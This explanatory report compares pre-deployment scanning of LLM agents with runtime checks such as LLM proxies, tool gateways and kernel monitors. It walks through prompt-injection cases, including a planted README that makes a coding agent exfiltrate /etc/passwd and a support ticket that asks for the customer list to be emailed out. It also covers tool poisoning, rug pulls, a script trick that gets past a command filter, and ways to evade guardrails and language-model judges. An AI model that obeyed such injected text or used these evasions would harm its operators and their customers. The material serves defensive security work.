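# Runtime checks on LLM agents compared with scanning before deployment

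## How an agent runs and where it can be checked

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Agents write and repair software, operate web browsers and process company data. Because agents take actions as well as answer questions, the people who run them want some assurance about what they will do.

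An agent can be checked before or after release. Before release, a security team can inspect the packaged program for known flaws and test it. After release, a runtime check on one of the agent's connections can inspect, record or block what passes through. Checking before release is the older practice and comes from ordinary software, where programmers have written down in advance what the program does. An agent's next action depends partly on text it has not read yet, so it can pass every scan and later follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page.

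Anyone who runs agents has to ask why they should add runtime checks to their existing scans, what those checks can detect and what they miss, and how they compare with a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), a bundle of scanning and monitoring tools for cloud software sold as one product. Many of the published answers to these questions come from companies that sell one of the tools.

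### One turn of an agent

The ordinary software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, a coding agent that Bolin helps build at OpenAI. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

The harness starts by assembling a request with three parts: general instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, and a list of messages. The tools include a web search, a shell that runs commands on the user's machine, and anything the user has added, such as a weather service. Before the user's message, the harness inserts messages about the current folder, the folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask permission. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank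 highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages.

The harness sends all of this to the model's server. The server turns the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens one after another. These form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the model produces a call to the shell with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the call and the file's contents to the end of the list and sends the whole list back. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

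Codex sends the complete conversation with every request. A service placed between the harness and the model therefore receives every tool result that the model receives, but it gets the model's reasoning only as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. The address of the model's server is a setting, so an operator can route the traffic through such a service first.

Many tools run outside the harness and connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Although Anthropic created MCP, the download figures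 make this claim reasonable.

Some of the harness's protections do not cover MCP tools. Codex confines its own shell to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that MCP tools are responsible for enforcing their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation, so the list in use may differ from the one a team reviewed before release.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies how steps are chosen as the main difference between agents and traditional software. Developers of traditional software largely program the sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps to suit the task and the input it receives. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, so what they read in one session can affect what they do in later ones.

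### Why text can take over an agent

By the second cycle of the loop, the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file are all in one sequence of text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

SQL injection is an older attack with a similar name, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data, so prompt injection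 may never be fully preventable.

Developers try to supply the missing separation by tagging each stretch of text with a role and training the model to rank the sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model internally distinguishes roles by these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed, the classifiers mostly assigned it to the role it sounded like.

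Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share that succeeded) rose with this internal confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The models in the paper include OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which is old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The more durable finding is the mechanism, which is that a command on a web page can work because it sounds like the user, whatever its label.

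An injection is direct when the attacker can write into the agent's input, as a member of the public can with a company's chatbot. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent fetches, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides in the CV an instruction to approve it for interview. Kim and colleagues also describe tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's name or description. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds injection through the supply chain, meaning the model's training data or the document store from which an agent retrieves background material.

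These attack routes differ in when the malicious content appears. A scan before deployment could find a poisoned tool description if it already exists, but not text that an attacker adds to a web page after release.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, staged an indirect attack of this later sort. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose README directed it to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts (/etc/passwd) and send it to an outside server, under the pretence that this was a build step. The attack did not require a flaw in the agent's own code.

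David C, whose centre has no product to sell, concludes that designers should put more effort into fixed rules that restrict what the system can do than into keeping hostile text away from the model. They should also log enough to notice an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may show up first.

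### Build, release, run

Most of the vocabulary for checking software before release comes from containers. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines a container image as a package with all the files required to run a container, an isolated running copy of an application. Developers build, test and sign the image, then store it in a registry. Deployment software later fetches the image and starts a copy. This does not change the image, and a team that wants a different program builds a new one. Inspecting an image is worthwhile because the files that pass inspection are the ones that run.

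This inspection is called an **image scan**, and it normally takes place during the build or while the image is stored in the registry. Trivy, a widely used scanner, checks an image's files for known vulnerabilities, unsafe settings, secrets such as passwords, and software licences, according to its *Container Image* documentation.

A **pre-flight check** is any other test of an agent before it starts work. It may scan the agent's code, tool descriptions or skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load), or it may run trial attacks. It happens at the end of the build or at release.

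Much of what steers an agent is not in its container image. The model often runs on another company's servers, and web pages and tickets arrive later. Chandramouli and colleagues advise storing an application's data outside its container, which for an agent would include its memory. Zheng and colleagues say it is impossible for a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, to determine what an agent will do. *AgentLoupe* (2026) argues the same because one request expands into a different set of system actions on each run. Both papers present their own monitoring tools, and they base this claim on how agents work rather than on a count of scanner failures. The argument is sound, but scans can still limit the damage. For example, an agent can't leak a password from its image if none is stored there.

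After the image scan, checks can continue at runtime through an **LLM proxy**, a service between the harness and the model that can read, change, block and log requests and responses. Operators run the LiteLLM proxy on their own servers and replace the model's address in the application's settings with the proxy's. LiteLLM then forwards each request to the real provider, and it can also filter content, mask personal data, enforce budgets and keep logs.

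A **tool gateway** does similar work between the harness and its tools. Docker's *MCP Gateway* receives a tool request, finds the right MCP server, starts it in a container if necessary, adds the credentials, applies restrictions and returns the result. Docker also markets an enterprise version that applies a customer's rules to each call and records the outcome. Vendors use the word "gateway" for both kinds of service, and some products, such as LiteLLM, carry both model and MCP traffic.

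A **kernel-level monitor** works lower down, in the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start a process or make a network connection, and the monitor records these requests, called system calls. Falco, an open-source monitor created by the security company Sysdig, checks these calls against a set of rules and raises an alert on, for example, an unexpected network connection. Some monitors can also block requests. Douglas (2025), a Sysdig employee, says the rival tool Tetragon offers enforcement inside the kernel.

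A **CNAPP** is a single platform that covers an application from the writing of its code to when it is running, according to Schneider and Smalley's *What is a CNAPP (cloud-native application protection platform)?* They wrote it for IBM, which sells security products, and trace the idea to the research firm Gartner. Microsoft's CNAPP, Defender for Cloud, combines security for the development pipeline, checks on cloud configuration and protection of running workloads, including containers. Because a CNAPP includes runtime protection as well as scanning, a comparison of "runtime checks" with "CNAPPs" wrongly treats overlapping categories as separate.

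### The agent's connections

The runtime tools differ mainly in where they attach. The harness sits between the model and the tool servers, and runs on top of the operating system.

| Connection | What crosses it | Check that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and model | The full conversation, including tool results; the model's replies and proposed tool calls | LLM proxy |
| Inside the harness | A proposed tool call and its arguments, just before the harness runs it | Permission prompt or policy engine |
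| Harness and tool servers | The tool call as sent, and the tool's result | Tool gateway |
| Harness, its child processes and the operating system | File, process and network operations | Kernel-level monitor |

A check can judge only what passes through the point where it runs. The measurements in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) start from this limit. A gateway has the full content of the tool requests that pass through it, but the harness can bypass it by starting a tool server as a local process on the same machine, and code that the agent runs can bypass it by opening a network connection directly. A monitor in the kernel records nearly every action of the agent and the processes it starts, but it doesn't record the content of messages, and its records are mixed with the activity of unrelated programs.

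The README attack would have left more evidence at some checkpoints than at others. An LLM proxy would have received the hidden prompt when the web page entered the next request, and then the command that the model proposed in reply. A tool gateway would have received nothing if the harness ran that command through its own shell. A kernel-level monitor would have recorded a process opening the account list and a connection to an outside server. The file access would have looked routine, because ordinary programs open that file all day to look up user names.

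Zheng and colleagues' monitor joins the two kinds of record. It copies the model traffic from the machine's encryption library, where the text is briefly readable, and matches it with kernel events by process, time and shared details such as file names. In the staged attack, it reduced 521 events to 37 and passed them to a second language model, which classified the agent's actions as inconsistent with building a project. This was one detection of an attack the researchers had written themselves, and they report no false positive rate, the share of harmless activity that the monitor would wrongly flag.

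## What checks before deployment find and what they leave open

### Image scans

A container image is a stack of layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. An image scanner unpacks the layers and lists the software inside them. It takes most of this list from package managers' records, such as a Linux system's database of installed packages or the file that specifies the exact library versions for a Python or JavaScript project.

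The scanner then looks up each package in databases of published vulnerabilities. Most entries list a range of affected versions and a CVE number, which is a public identifier for a single flaw. If the image contains version 2.3 of a library and the database lists a flaw that was fixed in version 2.4, the scanner reports it. The scanner only compares version numbers, so it doesn't establish whether the agent ever uses the faulty function. It also can't find unpublished flaws, and it may miss software that a developer copied into the image by hand, because no package manager recorded it.

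The scanner looks for secrets by searching the files for strings in the format of a password or access key. It has to search every layer, because a key that one build step adds and a later one deletes is still in the earlier layer. Finally, it checks settings, such as whether the program will run with administrator rights.

Docker's *From Hallucinations to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the company's own scanner, Docker Scout, which reports known CVEs, outdated libraries and unsafe base images, but the article gives no detection rate. Scanning an agent's image is useful but limited, because it finds only the kinds of flaws and secrets in the harness and its libraries that people already know how to recognise. Using a scanner also means trusting one more program, which can itself be compromised, as Trivy was.

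### The agent's own code

A flaw in the harness itself has no CVE number until somebody finds it, so teams also run static analysers over the source code. These tools compare code with rules that describe dangerous patterns, such as unchecked outside input reaching a shell command. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) measured how well this works on an agent. The "runtime" in the title is the harness, and the audit inspects its source code without running it.

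The audit covered one system, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can access the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and the researchers recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. They wrote new rules from the 229 of these published before April, then tested the rules on the 217 published later. The audit therefore measures how many known flaws an analyser can find again, rather than counting new ones.

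The widely used analysers Semgrep and CodeQL found 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules, and 31.3% combined. The agent-specific rules raised recall, the share of flaws found, to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. The standard rules mostly target web applications, and agents have flaws in other places. In one OpenClaw flaw, the harness copied the name of the working folder into the system prompt, so anyone who could name a folder could write instructions to the model.

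All of these figures are generous, because the researchers counted a flaw as found if the analyser reported anything in a file that the later fix changed. The extended rules had higher recall but low precision (the share of findings that are correct). When the researchers ran them on the whole of OpenClaw, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 from each and found that three of each 25 were right, a precision of 12%. The sample is small, but a team that used these rules would clearly spend much of its time on false alarms.

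Some flaws also have no pattern that a rule could match. For example, when a list of forbidden commands is missing an entry, the code looks the same as correct code.

### MCP servers and skills

A scanner for MCP servers first finds where the code registers each tool, then extracts the tool's name, its description and the function that implements it. It searches the description for text addressed to the model, such as an order to hide an action from the user, and searches the function for dangerous operations that outside input could reach. Some scanners use fixed patterns for this, and others use a language model.

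In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) applied 31 fixed patterns to the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and checked 294 of the findings by hand. Of these, 56% were correct, but precision varied widely by type of flaw. It was 93% for libraries with no fixed version, which a pattern can recognise from a single line, and 17% for command injection, where the scanner would have to trace what happens to the input later. The most common serious problem was exposure to the network without proper access control, which affected about 7% of servers after correction for false findings.

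Kraishan's scan found no tool poisoning, whereas *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported it on 47 of 414 servers. Kraishan scanned code from a registry, while *Exposed by Design* tested live servers on the internet, so the studies differ in both population and method. Kraishan also warns that pattern scans miss disguised instructions. The true rate of poisoned descriptions remains unclear, and a clean pattern scan is weak evidence that a description is safe.

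In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five scanning methods on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw in an isolated machine. They confirmed 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports and 70 of the 191 from AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that relies on a language model. Cisco's scanner made only two reports, both wrong, though the mode they used checks only whether a tool's code matches its description. The researchers' own scanner did best, with 124 of 150 reports confirmed. It still missed 44 real flaws that it found with its filters switched off, a setting that produced 369 extra reports.

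Some of the flaws arise only when tools are combined. In Zha and colleagues' example, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker gets the agent to write the forbidden command into a script and then run the script. The command tool checks only the text of the command, which no longer contains "rm". The researchers confirmed 19 such chains on nine of the 100 servers, and they could not produce the effect of any chain with its last tool alone. Their method looks for chains within one server. An agent that connects to several servers can also combine tools across them, and a person who reviewed each server separately had no reason to examine those combinations.

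Skills are harder to scan than code because much of a skill is plain-language instruction. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners and their own system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, with public rule collections | 73 | 49 |
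| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 68 | 5 |

Their system adds a trial run. An agent follows the skill's instructions in a sandbox for up to five minutes while the system records commands, file changes and network traffic. The agent skips harmful steps but notes that the skill asked for them. A language model then assesses the evidence. From the text of the skills alone, this model flagged 54 malicious and 21 benign skills; adding the record of the trial run changed those counts to 63 and 5. The trial run thus made the model much more accurate, although a skill that waits for a particular date or file may do nothing suspicious in five minutes. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is harder to interpret because Truong-Le and colleagues gave their own system a far larger model.

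More than half of this test set was malicious, and a public registry would have a much lower share. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates measured on the test set, Cisco's default scanner would flag 91 of the malicious skills and 5,445 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be right. Truong-Le and colleagues' system would flag 85 malicious skills and 825 harmless ones, so about 9 flags in 100 would be right. A team could review 910 skills by hand more easily than 5,536, but it could not simply block every flagged skill with either system.

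ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, displays results from three scanners. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the three disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two reviewers then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanner based on a language model had flagged an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, compared with 25% for VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and 22% for a static analyser. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. They were looking for more than malicious skills, which partly explains why the scanners' detection rates are so much lower than the best ones in the table.

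The scanners also look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry classed as malicious, while SkillSpector, which uses a language model, flagged 7%. For skills that the registry classed as suspicious, SkillSpector raised most of the warnings. A skill that passes one scanner may therefore still have problems that another is designed to find.

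### Trial attacks

Inspecting code and text can't show how the model will respond to a hostile instruction, so testers also attack the agent before release. They set up a copy of the agent with dummy data and harmless stand-ins for its tools, then hide hostile instructions in the kind of content it will read. They run each case several times because the model's output varies. This gives an attack success rate for one list of attacks on one version of the agent.

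Trial attacks can prove that an agent is vulnerable, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it is safe. If 300 trial attacks all failed, and real attacks were a random draw from the same source, the true success rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. But attackers choose their own text, and an adaptive attacker revises it after each failure. Ye and colleagues' experiments showed that wording matters a great deal.

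Published tests also leave large gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and extracted 660 pairs of an attack and a safeguard recommended to counter it. Only 278 of the pairs came with a direct test.

### The argument from live input

Before release, a team can inspect an agent's code and configuration and test its model on examples, but the live input that will also steer the agent doesn't exist yet. The main argument for runtime checks is that no scanner, however accurate, can inspect that input in advance.

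Docker, which sells runtime protection, uses a weaker version of the argument. In its example, an agent writes a deployment template that opens an internal service to the internet. A developer approves the template, the automated tests pass, and a customer database is exposed. Docker concludes that static review is not enough. But the dangerous setting was in the file before deployment, and a configuration scanner with a rule against public services could have flagged it, so the example supports better scanning as much as runtime checks. The only faults that a scan cannot catch in principle are those that arrive with live input or some other change after release.

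The argument also doesn't show how well runtime checks work. A check on live traffic receives the hostile text but must still recognise it as hostile, and only experiments can establish how often it does.

### What changes after approval

Some components may also change after a team inspects them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a "rug pull" in which a server passes its security review with harmless tool descriptions and later replaces them with poisoned ones. According to the catalogue, current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

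Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. In 40.6% of them, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. For most of these servers, only the wording of a description had changed, so the figure overstates the danger. A more worrying change affected 370 servers (4.2%), whose remote address moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but users can't tell a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its version history can't reveal a change in what a tool does.

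Tools change often. By the latest versions of the servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days and found that seven tools began behaving differently, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same.

One remedy is to pin the tool descriptions the team approved. The team stores a fingerprint of each description, a short code computed from the text, and the harness or tool gateway refuses the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. This catches a changed description, but not a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. The team could also repeat the scan at intervals, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how often live tools need rescanning.

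The model can change as well. A provider that hosts the model can update it without any change to the customer's image, and the results of earlier trial attacks may no longer apply. An agent's memory also changes with use. Truong-Le and colleagues' review of attacks describes how an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory during one session, where it has no effect until the agent recalls it in another. The image scan could not have found this text because it was planted after the scan.

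### An instruction in a support ticket

Suppose a company runs a support agent in a container with no known vulnerabilities and no stored secrets. The agent summarises tickets, and it can also look up customer records and send email. A week after release, someone files a ticket about a late parcel. The ticket ends by asking the agent to export the customer list and email it to an outside address so that the delivery can be verified.

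| Stage | Information available | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image scan | Harness, libraries and settings | No known flaw |
| Scan of the tools | Code and descriptions of the lookup and email tools | The agent can read customer data and send it out |
| Trial attacks | Hostile tickets that the testers wrote | How often the agent obeyed those tickets |
| LLM proxy, after release | The real ticket, then the email that the model proposes | A request that has nothing to do with summarising |
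| Tool gateway, after release | The email's recipient and contents | Customer data on its way to an outside address |

The image scan's result was correct, and it would still be correct after the theft. The email is an ordinary call to an approved tool with a valid credential. It is a theft because of the combination of the task, the contents and the recipient, which came together only after release. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which a hidden prompt in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

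However, one of the early checks, the list of tools, did show that an agent for summarising tickets could read the customer list and email strangers. If the company had removed the email tool, and the agent had no other way to send data out, the same ticket could at worst have produced a bad summary.

### The case for limits set in advance

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, argues on these grounds that controls before the run matter more than detection during it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and protecting credentials, so the argument favours its products. The reasoning is still good. An agent that uses a valid access key looks normal. A coding agent, for example, may read a settings file, extract a key from it and send a web request. Each step is routine, so a monitor may detect the theft only from the full sequence, after the key has left the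 machine. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach prevents this theft without relying on the monitor.

McDaniel would first list all agents and MCP servers, remove exposed credentials and restrict what agents may do. He would also plant decoy credentials that raise an alarm when somebody uses them, and reserve runtime detection for manipulation that nobody can predict. He says that attackers took more than ten valid credentials from over 44% of developer laptops, but the caption of his chart limits this figure to machines compromised in one attack campaign. He doesn't measure how much harm restricting agents in advance prevents.

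Limits also can't remove access that the task needs. If the support agent has to reply to customers, the company can restrict its emails to the address on the ticket. But the attacker in this example is the customer who filed the ticket, and could ask for the data in the reply. The company would also need to limit the agent's lookups to that customer's records. The file-writing attack that Zha and colleagues describe shows how a limit on one tool can fail because of what another tool permits, so a team has to consider an agent's permissions together.

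People choose these limits before the run, but software has to enforce them during it. A rule about permitted recipients has no effect until a tool gateway or the email service applies it to a message. David C favours fixed rules of this kind, which still apply when hostile text goes undetected.

### Official guidance

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for operators of autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI systems took unintended actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

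Most of the NCSC's advice concerns limits on agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that operators should decide how much autonomy an agent needs, write down what it must never do, and always run it in a sandbox. They should block network access by default where possible and allow only the connections the agent needs. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials that expire quickly. The NCSC warns against relying only on prompts or only on a model's built-in safeguards.

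Several of these measures need a component that works while the agent runs. If a list of permitted connections is too coarse, the NCSC suggests a proxy that requires manual approval for traffic outside agreed boundaries. A proxy can also add credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them. Operators should keep transcripts of the agent's activity alongside network and access logs, and be able to stop the agent immediately. In earlier guidance from May 2026, the NCSC said that organisations should not deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

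The joint guidance with the phishing example, which NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates to 1 May 2026, supports the same conclusion. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the guidance strongly recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also advises companies that deploy agents to use sandboxes, minimal permissions, monitoring, and checks on inputs and outputs. Its members sell the models, so they have an interest in leaving this work to customers, but its recommendations closely match the government advice.

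In August 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a plan to adapt its catalogue of security controls for federal systems (SP 800-53) to AI, including autonomous agents. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes the project's concept paper, which is a framework for future controls rather than finished instructions.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a catalogue called *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*. McDaniel reports that makers of runtime detection tools increasingly label their alerts with its categories. A buyer can use the labels to compare which threats two products claim to cover, but not how often each product catches them.

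## How an LLM proxy handles a request and a response

An LLM proxy is well placed to enforce rules on live traffic because the harness sends it the whole conversation with every request. The technical documentation for LiteLLM and for AISIX, a gateway made by API7, explains the steps in detail. Both products have paid versions, but their documentation is a fairly good source because much of it covers gaps that customers have to plan around.

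Suppose a coding agent has read a settings file that contains an access key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The harness adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model.

### Routing and authentication

The simplest way to send this request through a proxy is to replace the model's address in the agent's settings with the proxy's address. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Cloudflare tells users to set one variable to its gateway's address and add a header with a gateway token, which leaves the agent's code unchanged.

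Many coding tools have no such setting. Coder's *AI Gateway Proxy* handles these tools by intercepting their network traffic. Normally the agent encrypts its request so that only the model provider can read it, and checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the provider. Coder's proxy presents its own certificate, decrypts traffic to a list of AI providers and passes it on for checking. The operator must first make the agent's machine trust that certificate and then guard its private key, because a thief could use the key to impersonate the provider.

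Neither method stops a program on the machine from connecting to a provider directly. To prevent that, the operator also has to block the other outbound routes. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox forces every outbound connection through a proxy, which refuses any destination that the policy doesn't list.

When the request arrives, the proxy identifies the sender. LiteLLM issues virtual keys that work only at the proxy and keeps the provider's real key in the proxy's configuration. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the proxy checks that the virtual key is valid and within its budget, then applies rate limits to the key, the user, the team and the whole server. These checks don't examine the request's content, but they can cut off an agent stuck in an expensive loop.

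### What each check receives

The proxy then parses the request into its parts. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* lists the parts that a check, which vendors call a guardrail, can receive: text, images, tool definitions, tool calls, and messages with their roles. Fiddler's check for LiteLLM, however, reads text and tool-call arguments but not tool definitions, so it would miss a poisoned tool description.

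A proxy can work as documented, with a good detector installed, and still forward text that the detector never received. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX doesn't screen files that an application uploads through a provider's file service, and its usage records don't show that the files were skipped. A check that an operator attaches to one model also doesn't run when an application sends its request to a group containing that model. In LiteLLM, an application can name the checks it wants in each request, so a check runs on every request only if the operator turns it on by default.

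If the input checks pass, LiteLLM chooses a deployment of the model, translates the request into the provider's format and sends it. If the call fails, LiteLLM can retry or fall back to another model. Output checks then examine the reply, including any proposed tool call, and LiteLLM returns the reply to the harness. It writes its spending records and logs afterwards, in the background, so they don't slow the agent down.

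### Five kinds of check

Checking for **fixed patterns** takes the least computation. The AWS key in the settings file has a recognisable format, the letters "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. LiteLLM has a built-in filter that searches for such formats, and for lists of keywords, without calling any outside service. LangWatch's *Policy Rules*, which apply patterns to tool names and web addresses, run in microseconds.

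Patterns are much weaker against prompt injection because it has no fixed format. One of LiteLLM's rules blocks text that combines "enable" with "no restrictions", and an attacker can evade it by using other words. Such rules also flag harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection that a security team's agent reads, because it will contain many of the listed phrases.

**Exact matching** searches for secrets that the operator has already registered, so it needs access to those secrets, but they don't need to have a recognisable format. It rarely raises a false alarm, because a long random key almost never appears by chance. It misses a secret if the text has changed form. Varlock, a tool that keeps real credentials away from an agent, removes known secrets from text responses, but lets responses through unexamined if they are compressed or larger than 2 MB. The agent's own process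 can request compression.

A **trained classifier** is a model that learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, such as the likelihood that it contains an injection. The operator chooses the threshold score at which the proxy acts. One sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Guardrails* sets the threshold for detecting personal data at 0.8 for card numbers and 0.6 for email addresses. Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. A classifier can recognise a reworded attack that no pattern covers, but nobody can tell by inspecting it which wordings it will miss.

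An operator can use a **second language model as judge** and write its criteria in plain language. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 100, and the proxy blocks the text if the weighted average is below a threshold, which is 80 by default. A high score on one criterion can therefore offset a low score on another. Suppose "the request concerns this project" has a weight of 60 and "no outsider is giving instructions" has a weight of 40. Scores of 100 and 50 average exactly 80, so the request passes despite scoring only 50 on the criterion that matters for security.

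A judge can also be inconsistent. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and Kong's *AI LLM as Judge Policy* recommends a high temperature of 2, even though it notes that a lower one makes the output more deterministic. The judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can write instructions for the judge as well as for the agent.

**Written rules on tools** apply to the actions the model proposes. In an example from LiteLLM, the model may call "send_email" only if every recipient's address is at the company's own domain, and the proxy refuses any tool that no rule mentions. This would have stopped the email in the support-ticket example even if nothing had recognised the ticket as hostile. But whoever writes the rules has to know the permitted values in advance, and a rule on shell commands would miss the file-writing trick that Zha and colleagues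 describe.

| Kind of check | What it needs | Deterministic? | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | A known format or phrase | Yes | Rewording or encoding |
| Exact matching | The secrets themselves | Yes | A secret in encoded, split or compressed form |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples and a threshold | Usually, for one fixed version | Attacks unlike the training examples |
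| Language model as judge | Written criteria and an extra model call | No | Text that misleads the judge |
| Rules on tools | Permitted tools and arguments | Yes | Harm done through permitted values |

A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same input, though not necessarily the right one, so a team can test it once and rely on the test result until somebody changes the rule.

### What happens after a match

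In the example, the input check finds the AWS key before the request leaves for the provider. The proxy could **redact** the key, replacing it with a tag that identifies what was removed. The model can still explain the rest of the settings file. Redaction isn't always possible. Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks its models produce, and the harness sends those blocks back with later requests. Changing the text would invalidate the signature, so AISIX forwards it unedited unless the operator has chosen to block such requests.

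**Warning** means letting the text through and recording the match. AISIX calls this monitor mode and logs what the check would have blocked or redacted. A team can use this mode to see how often a new check would interfere with ordinary work before they enforce it.

The effect of blocking depends on whether the proxy blocks a request to the model or a tool call. When AISIX blocks a request to the model, the harness receives an error and the model never runs. When a check blocks an MCP tool call that LiteLLM would carry out, the model by default receives the refusal as the tool's result, according to LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*. The agent can then look for a permitted way to finish its task or, if an attacker controls it, another way to do harm. Operators who would rather stop the run can make LiteLLM fail the whole request.

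**Asking a person** for approval usually works better in the harness, which can pause before it runs a tool. A proxy has to keep a network request open while it waits, and the request may time out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that treats each tool call from the model as a proposal. The application that hosts the agent authorises the call according to a permission mode, or asks the user to confirm it. The paper presents a design and offers no formal safety guarantees.

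### Streamed replies

Models usually send their replies in small pieces as they produce them. This makes a chat feel faster, but a check on the first piece can't take account of the rest.

A proxy can hold back the reply until the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for streamed replies. In the default mode, the service buffers one or more pieces of the reply, scans them and then releases them. In the alternative mode, it releases each piece immediately, scans in the background and blocks whatever comes after a match. The second mode adds no delay, but it can't redact anything, and the user may read the offending text before the scan finds it.

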